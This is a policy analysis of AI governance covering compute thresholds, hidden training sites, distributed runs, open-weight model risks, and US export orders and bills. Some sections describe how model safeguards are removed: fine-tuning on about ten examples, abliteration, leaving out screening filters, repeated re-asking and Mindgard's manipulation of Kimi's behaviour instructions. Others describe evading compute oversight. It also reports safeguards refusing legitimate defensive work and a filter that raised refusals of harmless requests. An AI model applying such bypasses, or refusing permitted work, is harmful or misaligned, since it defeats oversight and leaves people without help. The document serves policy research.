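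Cooling equipment makes large computing sites easier to spot. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller sites are harder to spot because they can use common cooling equipment. At 100 kilowatts, packaged air conditioners are enough, and 43% of US commercial buildings have them.

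The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts comes from a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and none drew between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results do not show where in that range the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten report no figure for false alarms. Intelligence agencies may well do better, with or without such a program.

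Electricity records could provide a second, independent clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts and 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, the latter few enough for officials to check each one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and an operator hiding a data centre could generate electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

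Public researchers are finding more of the large sites. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. By September 2026 its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI learns of sites from news, satellite images and earlier work, then estimates their size from permits, company documents and the cooling units it can count, according to its *Methodology*. Its *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* page shows a site in the United States that, at one stage of construction, had three finished buildings with an estimated 16 megawatts and 20,000 H100-equivalents, not far above Koopmanschap and Barten's limit.

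Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites below 100 megawatts, and that together these could hold a lot of compute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses it.

Better chips also make the 10-megawatt limit less useful. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page puts that data centre at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, a 2.7-fold rise in compute per megawatt. At the 2028 ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months. A site with only the newest chips would be faster. In 2028, a developer could therefore train a model above the state-law threshold in a building that satellites can barely detect, even with no improvement in methods.

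### How fast the requirement is falling

Methods will almost certainly improve too, but researchers disagree widely about how quickly. In several older estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to fourfold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, including Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess is meant to include the training that follows a model's first big run, which most estimates measure poorly.

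*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher works, gives an estimate at the high end. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Averaging the lines with subjective weights gives 60-fold a year, while the median line gives 16-fold. Epoch AI distrusts this kind of estimate because each line rests on only a few models, and it has seen the method produce an estimate of 30,000-fold.

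Here is what some of these rates would mean for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, if its developer wanted to finish in 90 days with chips running at 35% of top speed.

| Fall per year | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 |
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 9,200 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,100 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 370 |
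| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 15 |

Even at the slowest rate, the run would fit in a site below 10,000 H100-equivalents within two years. At tenfold a year, it would fit in a few shipping containers. The last row is hard to believe, and Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt even the tenfold row. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different.

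One explanation is that most of the gain came from better training data. That would be bad for thresholds, because a small developer with good data can benefit as much as a large one. The other explanation is that some improvements help much more in large runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same accuracy in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The researchers extrapolated a more than 20,000-fold gain at 10^23 FLOP.

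Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a claim that a handful of improvements like this account for the vast majority of apparent progress in the first stage of training. If so, much of the measured fall came from developers running larger jobs. Someone with only a thousand chips would then gain less than shown in the table, and thresholds would last longer. But the evidence is weak, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the claim extrapolates to a scale a hundred thousand times larger.

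Some improvement has clearly reached small training runs. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on a standard test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given level of performance. A regulator looking only at FLOP would treat the two models alike.

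### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, can in one step cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a copy of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24, well under every threshold now in law. The ratio may well not hold, since DistilBERT was a small model with narrow uses, but even a copy that took three times as much compute would stay under 10^25.

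The Commission's counting rules make this easier. A developer must count the compute used to generate the parent model's answers, unless those answers are public, but not the compute used to train the parent. If another company owns the parent, the developer may not know how much compute the answers took.

Unlike better algorithms, distillation requires access to the stronger model. A company with a closed model can watch for customers who request millions of answers and cut them off, so it might notice copying that a training threshold would miss.

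### One run in many buildings

In an ordinary training run, all the chips combine their results after every step. This requires very fast connections, which is the main reason developers put the chips in one place. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results and repeating the process. Far less data travels between the groups, so they can be in different buildings or cities.

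Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could all pass for supermarkets from outside. If splitting a run across them lost no efficiency, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 33 days and 10^26 in 330. In practice, it would lose some efficiency, and every extra site needs staff who might talk, which makes the run harder to hide.

A limit on total training compute still legally applies to a run spread across several sites, because the total FLOP is the same wherever the chips are. A limit on the speed of a single cluster is easier to escape. Under the revoked US executive order, for example, ten buildings that exchanged updates over slow lines would not have counted as one cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten add that low-bandwidth methods could eventually let people train models on consumer graphics cards, which none of the tracking plans cover well.

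### Compute spent after the main run

Regulators set compute thresholds when a model's abilities came mostly from its first big training run. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from later stages, though larger first runs still help. Developers refine the trained model for specific tasks and let it use more compute on each answer, so that it can work through intermediate steps before replying.

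The Commission's rules cover the refining, since the developer has to add later training to its total. But a training threshold cannot count the compute a model uses to answer questions. If a user gives a model ten times as much compute per question, it may solve problems it could not solve before, and the developer still reports the same training total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while AI compute as a whole grew 2.6-fold. A model that seemed harmless when a few thousand people could afford long answers may need another look when millions can. The Commission can respond if it notices such a model, because its criteria for singling out a model below the threshold include the number of users and access to tools.

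### What keeps the leaders in view

The compute needed for a fixed ability is falling, but the largest training runs have grown. Ansari cites evidence that training compute at the frontier doubled about every six months over 13 years, or grew roughly fourfold a year. If that continued, a developer training with 10^26 FLOP today would use 1.6 × 10^27 in two years, and the leaders would exceed a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 by an ever wider margin.

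There are signs that training compute is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's post, it grew little over the previous year, even though models improved. Total spending is still rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending grows fourfold a year. That money also pays for research and for serving customers, so the total doesn't show how large the company's training runs are, only how large a run it could afford.

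The leading developers are also easy to identify. Google's Omaha site draws more than 20 times the minimum power that satellites can reliably detect, and the companies behind such sites announce them, apply for permits and report their costs to investors. Regulators will probably be able to name the developers that could train the strongest model of 2029.

### A filter or a false guide

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders can check it. By contrast, test results are available only after a model exists, and user numbers only after its release. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, so they would use a threshold to decide which models officials examine, then base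 the developer's obligations on the results. They also expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures.

The EU's system follows this plan fairly closely. When a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its developer and officials begin discussing it. The developer can contest the classification, and officials can also designate models below the threshold. For the largest companies, this should still work in 2029 however algorithms change, because those companies will keep using as much compute as they can afford.

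The argument against compute thresholds is that they miss capable models. Officials who relied on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have examined DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which each took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP or less to train. These omissions will become more serious as the compute needed for a given ability falls, and raising the threshold to spare smaller companies will add to them. If the Commission raised its threshold fourfold a year, in step with frontier training compute, while the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. A model with an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach today would then take 10^23, which is 1,600 times less than the threshold.

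A missed model is also more likely to come from a developer that officials know little about. Revenue tests like those in the state laws do not help, since a small company with an efficient method would fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds. Officials might believe that a short list of reported models included all the dangerous ones.

Heim and Koessler's argument still holds despite this criticism, as long as a threshold only triggers scrutiny and officials have another way to find efficient models. It does not apply to a ban that relies on the threshold. To keep a dangerous ability out of reach, a government would have to lower the limit every year, and the limit would soon cover sites too small to find. Scher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, which is why their treaty would restrict research as well as compute. For the pathogen ban of 2029, a limit on training compute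 would be a reasonable way to stop the largest companies from building the forbidden model first, but it would probably stop working against other developers within a few years.

### Measurements that would decide it

The most direct test would compare compute with dangerous ability in existing models. Testers at a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could measure how much help every strong model since 2023 gives with hacking or biology, and record its training compute. They could then calculate what share of the dangerous models fell below the compute threshold when released. If that share stayed near zero for models released in 2026, the threshold would still be working. If the share rose each year, regulators would know roughly how long the threshold would remain useful. Many developers keep their compute secret, but the European Commission receives a figure, to two significant digits,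 for each model above its threshold, and could ask developers of models below it for the same.

Larger experiments could show whether improvements in training methods help small runs as much as big ones. Researchers would train models with the methods of several years, at scales from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, varying the training data and the algorithms separately. A single run at the largest scale would occupy a thousand H100s for a little over three days, so a government laboratory could afford dozens. Developers would also have to disclose how they divide their compute between the main training run and the training that follows it, because Epoch AI finds too little public data on the latter to identify a trend.

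The missing evidence on detection is how well analysts can find sites between 1 and 10 megawatts. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, and officials could use those disclosures to test this. Analysts who had not seen the disclosures would search satellite images and electricity records for the same sites, and officials would then count how many sites the analysts found and how many ordinary buildings they flagged by mistake. Another trial could spread one large training run over ten small sites and measure how much efficiency it lost. If the loss were only a few per cent, ten ordinary-looking buildings could do the work of one large data centre.

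## What publishing a model's weights changes

A limit on training compute does not restrict a model that already exists, so what governments can do about that model depends heavily on whether its developer publishes the weights. Several strong open-weight models came out in 2026, and government testers examined some of them, which provided better evidence on how much publication changes.

### Control that ends with release

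In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs the models itself. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing and would have had no accounts to ban.

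Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies still have a little control over how people use it. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Cloud companies that run open models for customers can watch for abuse and close accounts, but a customer they turn away can try another company or buy a machine to run the model.

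A closed service can add hidden marks to the text and images it generates, which helps people identify them later, but Tse and colleagues note that someone running an open model privately can leave the marks out. Attackers can also study an open model at leisure to find weaknesses that it shares with similar closed ones. Researchers are working on marks inside the weights so that investigators could trace an altered copy to the original model, but people can remove these too, with some effort.

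### Why safeguards come off

Developers usually add safeguards late in training, after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including chemistry and descriptions of malicious software. They train it further on examples of declining harmful requests, which changes how it responds but removes little of what it learned earlier. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to comply with such requests instead. Because the model retains what it learned, this can take very few examples, and Qi and colleagues found that ten were enough.

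Another technique, called abliteration, edits the weights to weaken the internal patterns that lead the model to refuse. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and someone running the model privately can leave them out.

Altering the largest models takes skill and expensive hardware, but only one team has to do it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can publish its altered version for people with no special skill to download. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many of these are probably small models or near-duplicates, so the count is a measure of how common the practice is, not of how much danger it adds.

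Recent open models had few safeguards against being used for hacking to remove. The UK AI Security Institute tested two of them for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. One, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

People get around closed models' safeguards too, often just by wording requests cleverly. Mindgard, a security company, got around the safeguards of Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 in a week, mainly by interfering with the instructions for how the model should behave. The model then produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard did not need to change the weights, so a similar trick might work on a closed service, but the company running that service could notice the attack and block it for every user.

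### Adding up small risks

Supporters of open weights often reply that a new model adds little to what people can already do. Researchers call the added risk marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. The idea is sensible, because withholding a model that only repeats what a search engine would find protects nobody.

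The result depends on what testers compare the model with. Suppose 100 untrained people attempt a dangerous laboratory task using only the web, and five succeed. Six open models are then released over a year, and testers repeat the experiment with each. A regulator blocks any release that adds more than five successes to the previous model's total.

| Help available | Successes out of 100 | Added since the previous release | Added since web search alone |
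| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 5 | | |
| Model 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| Model 4 | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Model 5 | 24 | 4 | 19 |
| Model 6 | 28 | 4 | 23 |

All six models pass, although a single model that raised the number from 5 to 28 would have failed badly. If the regulator had compared each model with web search alone, it would have blocked the second model.

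The numbers are invented, but real trials would also have trouble measuring small steps. With 100 people per model, a rise from 20 successes to 24 could easily be chance. Testers would need roughly 1,700 people per model to detect that rise reliably, though 100 would be enough to make the rise from 5 to 28 obvious. A regulator that compares each model only with the last one could therefore find "no significant difference" six times in a row while the total risk rose more than fivefold.

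Comparing every model with a fixed starting point has a weakness too. Once Model 5 is public, blocking Model 6 prevents four successes, not 23, and it prevents none if another developer publishes an equally capable model the next month. So marginal risk is a reasonable measure for a developer deciding about one release, provided others would not follow its lead, but a poor one for a government writing a rule for every release. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that small increases can add up to a substantial rise in overall risk.

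OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It also trained versions of the models for harmful uses to see what an attacker could get out of them. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability, but Bengio and colleagues report that the versions trained for harmful uses fell short of the company's threshold for high capability.

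That test was more realistic than most because it measured the model after an attack on its safeguards. But the best models on the biology test were already within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which left too little room for higher scores to show much difference between strong models.

Moonshot set a looser standard in October 2026, saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That frontier includes closed models, which their developers can monitor. Under this rule, open models could improve at hacking as fast as closed ones, as long as they stayed slightly behind.

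### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models shows how much warning a government might get. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, designed to compare models over time.

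Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

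Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions get into training data, which raises scores without making the model as useful as they suggest. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspects that Kimi K3's scores overstate its ability and guesses that it was about six months behind, not the three that Raschka measures.

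The lag between open and closed models also changes quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap on its chart at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, a little over four months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, fell further behind after its release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put it three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Closed developers had released stronger models in between, though changes to the index may account for part of the difference.

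### The lag in hacking

For a regulator, how far open models lag behind closed ones in particular dangerous abilities matters more than how far they lag in general ability, and testers have measured this lag best for hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the network attack. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

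AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, open models would match those two models between August and November 2026.

In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models.

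| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best US closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for turning known software flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Times an attack gained full control to run code, out of 41 | | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |

The 76% average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes successfully attack a small, badly defended network without further help once someone had given it a way in.

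Three months later, Moonshot announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. If that test is about as hard as the one the governments used, on which Kimi K3 scored 32%, the new model is roughly level with the best American models of July. This comparison is a guess, because the two tests may differ a lot. If it is right, the open release in November would fall within the range implied by AISI's earlier estimate of the lag.

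### What a few months' notice is worth

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. When a closed model can do something dangerous, organisations have some months to repair their software and strengthen their defences before anyone can download a model that does the same. In four months, a government can warn hospitals and banks or use powers it already has, but it can seldom create new powers. That is too little time for most of the measures governments might want, including new controls on chips.

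Officials get the notice only if somebody tests the closed model for that ability when it comes out. They could get more notice if companies told them about models still in development, because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. They may also get no notice, because an open model could be the first to gain a dangerous skill. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, an open model, beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

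Once a model's weights are published, defenders also have to move faster. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases. The attacks needed only one click from the user.

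### Leaving knowledge out

Because anyone with the weights can undo a model's refusals, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be about ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. Tse and colleagues report that recent studies found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks, but Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

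Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent test of the idea in a strong model. Moonshot removed hacking material from the data for a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company kept general programming material. The released model scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of 33% for Kimi K3.

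Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

The effect may have been so small for at least two reasons. Moonshot built the new model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so whatever the base had learned about hacking was still there. Finding a flaw in a program also takes much the same skill as writing a good one. Filtering may work better for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialist texts that a developer can leave out without making the model worse at most other things.

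The 81% figure describes the model as Moonshot published it. Someone with enough computing power could train that model on the missing material, so the figure also doesn't show how well the filter's effect would last.

Tse and colleagues point out that even when filtering leaves a model with no knowledge of a subject, the model can still use documents that a user gives it, so a person who already has the dangerous papers could ask the model to explain them. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

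The other main approach is to train a model so that its safeguards resist later changes, but results so far are poor. Several methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but they tend only to hide it, and researchers have broken leading versions by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues add that the usual tests of such safeguards can make them look more durable than they are. Some researchers are now trying to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could hold back at release, but they have shown this only in small models.

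Z.AI, a co-publisher of that framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages as one of its safeguards. It let selected security partners test the model first, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start, though GLM-5.3 is the model that produced the Firefox attacks.

### Evidence of benefits

Publishing weights most clearly benefits research that needs direct access to them. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research, and Will DePue could look for traces of banned chips only in models whose weights were published.

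Open weights also make independent checks easier. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their tests, which made their estimate of its overall ability less certain. After the release, outsiders could test the model outside Moonshot's service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared that service, which filters requests, with the official weights running without the filter on another company's machines. The model reasoned before answering in only one of the two setups, so differences in the results may not come from the filter, but others can now repeat the comparison with that flaw corrected.

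Evaluators can test a model well without its weights being published. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Governments can negotiate this kind of access, but a university or a two-person research group usually can't.

The best example of open weights helping defenders is still the response to the attack on Hugging Face, when staff turned to an open model after closed ones had refused to help. According to CBS News, the closed models' safeguards had misclassified the staff's analysis of the attack as an attempted attack. Open models can also be cheaper, which helps both defenders and attackers. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

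Evidence of wider economic benefits is thinner. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost double the year before, and more than 200,000 text models on Hugging Face in 2025. These figures measure the use of open models, not what people would have done without them. Özcan and colleagues also found estimates of financial gains, but these are for open science and open-source software and may not apply to open models. Strong models don't always attract many users, either. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point.

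### Why size matters

People who argue about "open models" often have different models in mind. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a small model that summarises notes on a clinic's own computer poses a very different risk from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

Safeguards also matter more in larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models grow. Removing a small model's safeguards adds little danger because the model has few dangerous capabilities.

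A rule covering only models near the frontier would therefore preserve much of the benefit. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models, of which only 23 beat every earlier open model. A regulator that examined only those 23 would not have affected the developers of the other 301. Tse and colleagues also limit their framework to models near the frontier.

Some benefits depend on the largest models. Hugging Face's staff needed a strong model to investigate the attack, and researchers who want to understand frontier models can learn only a limited amount from small ones. A limit based on size would also become outdated, as a compute threshold would, so it would work better as a first filter for choosing which models to test than as a ban.

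### Experiments on models that are already public

Because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, anyone can test how hard its filter is to undo without Moonshot's permission. AISI or another government laboratory could give separate teams budgets of, say, $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million, and ask each to restore the hacking ability that the filter removed. Their target would be Moonshot's unfiltered score of 90.5%. If the $1,000 team reached it, filtering late in training would be close to useless against anyone determined. If only the $10 million team did, filtering would stop most criminals but not states. The laboratory would have to keep the retrained models private.

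Trials with people would measure marginal risk directly. Testers would give volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, and compare those using an open model with its safeguards removed to those using only the web. The web-only group should have the same tools in every trial, so that each model is compared with the same baseline. Testing one model a year against that baseline would cost less than testing every release against the last, and would miss less of the increase in risk.

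Records of misuse are harder to interpret. Developers of closed models report the accounts they ban, but nobody collects the equivalent for open models, so a raw count would make closed models look more dangerous. Police and security companies could correct for this by recording which models they find on attackers' machines. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and that this was not evidence of safety. It is weak evidence of safety, because the models of 2025 were much less capable than later ones. Stronger evidence would be a count by investigators that stayed near zero as models improved.

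Security teams could record how often closed models refuse to help them during real attacks, and whether giving vetted defenders access solves the problem. If it does, defenders will have much less need for the strongest open models. If vetted teams are still refused help during attacks, the case for publishing those models gets stronger.

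## What governments can do before and after weights are published

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, no such order could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

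### How the June order worked and ended

The department used an "is-informed" letter, in which officials tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* gives the time of the letter as 5:21 pm, and the models were offline the same day. Officials can send such a letter without making a public rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about this one appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. The letter covered foreigners inside the country because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

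The government withdrew Fable 5, a closed model, after Amazon reported that its researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it is right, the government acted over something that people could already do with other models.

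On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model became available again the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give government testers early access to its strongest models, tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and provide computing power for government tests.

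Compulsion seems to have mattered with Fable, since Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI was more accommodating. The Center for American Progress describes how it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

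Using this power has drawbacks. National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned President Trump that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Buyers who fear a shutdown can download the leading Chinese models instead. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. Much of that share is due to price, so it is not a measure of how much buyers fear a shutdown.

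### Bills that would require approval first

The department relied on export law because no US statute lets the government approve or refuse a model's release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that would change this. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of tests and give the government power to block dangerous models.

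| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Rule on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

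The timing of a government check matters more for open weights than for closed models, because nobody can withdraw an open model that officials approved by mistake. The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act include a check before release. A power to block a release works only if officials know it is coming and can decide in time.

Supporters of stronger rules have made progress since July. The first version of the FRONTIER Act required large developers to publish a safety plan, register with the government and be audited yearly, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. ARI, a US advocacy group, objected that this version left developers to decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. The revised version lets the government block their release.

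None of the three is law. This Congress ends in early January 2027, when its unfinished bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could slow the industry, and he can veto bills. The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one with a Republican sponsor. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the draft became law in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, just in time for the imagined pathogen ban.

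Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would have the Department of Homeland Security require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let it order a shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that gives its model away may never earn that much from it, so the bill would not cover many open models. It would in effect ban publishing the few that met both conditions, because their developers could not shut down other people's copies.

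All these bills work only if US courts can punish the developer. They would be enforceable against Amazon, which publishes the strongest American open model, but not against Moonshot, which publishes the strongest one in the world.

### The White House framework leaves out open models

The Trump administration already reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework it presented to companies on 4 August 2026. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models that have leading abilities and pose national security risks, and that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A company gives the government a nearly finished model for 30 days, keeps it in a high-security environment during that time and logs everyone who uses it.

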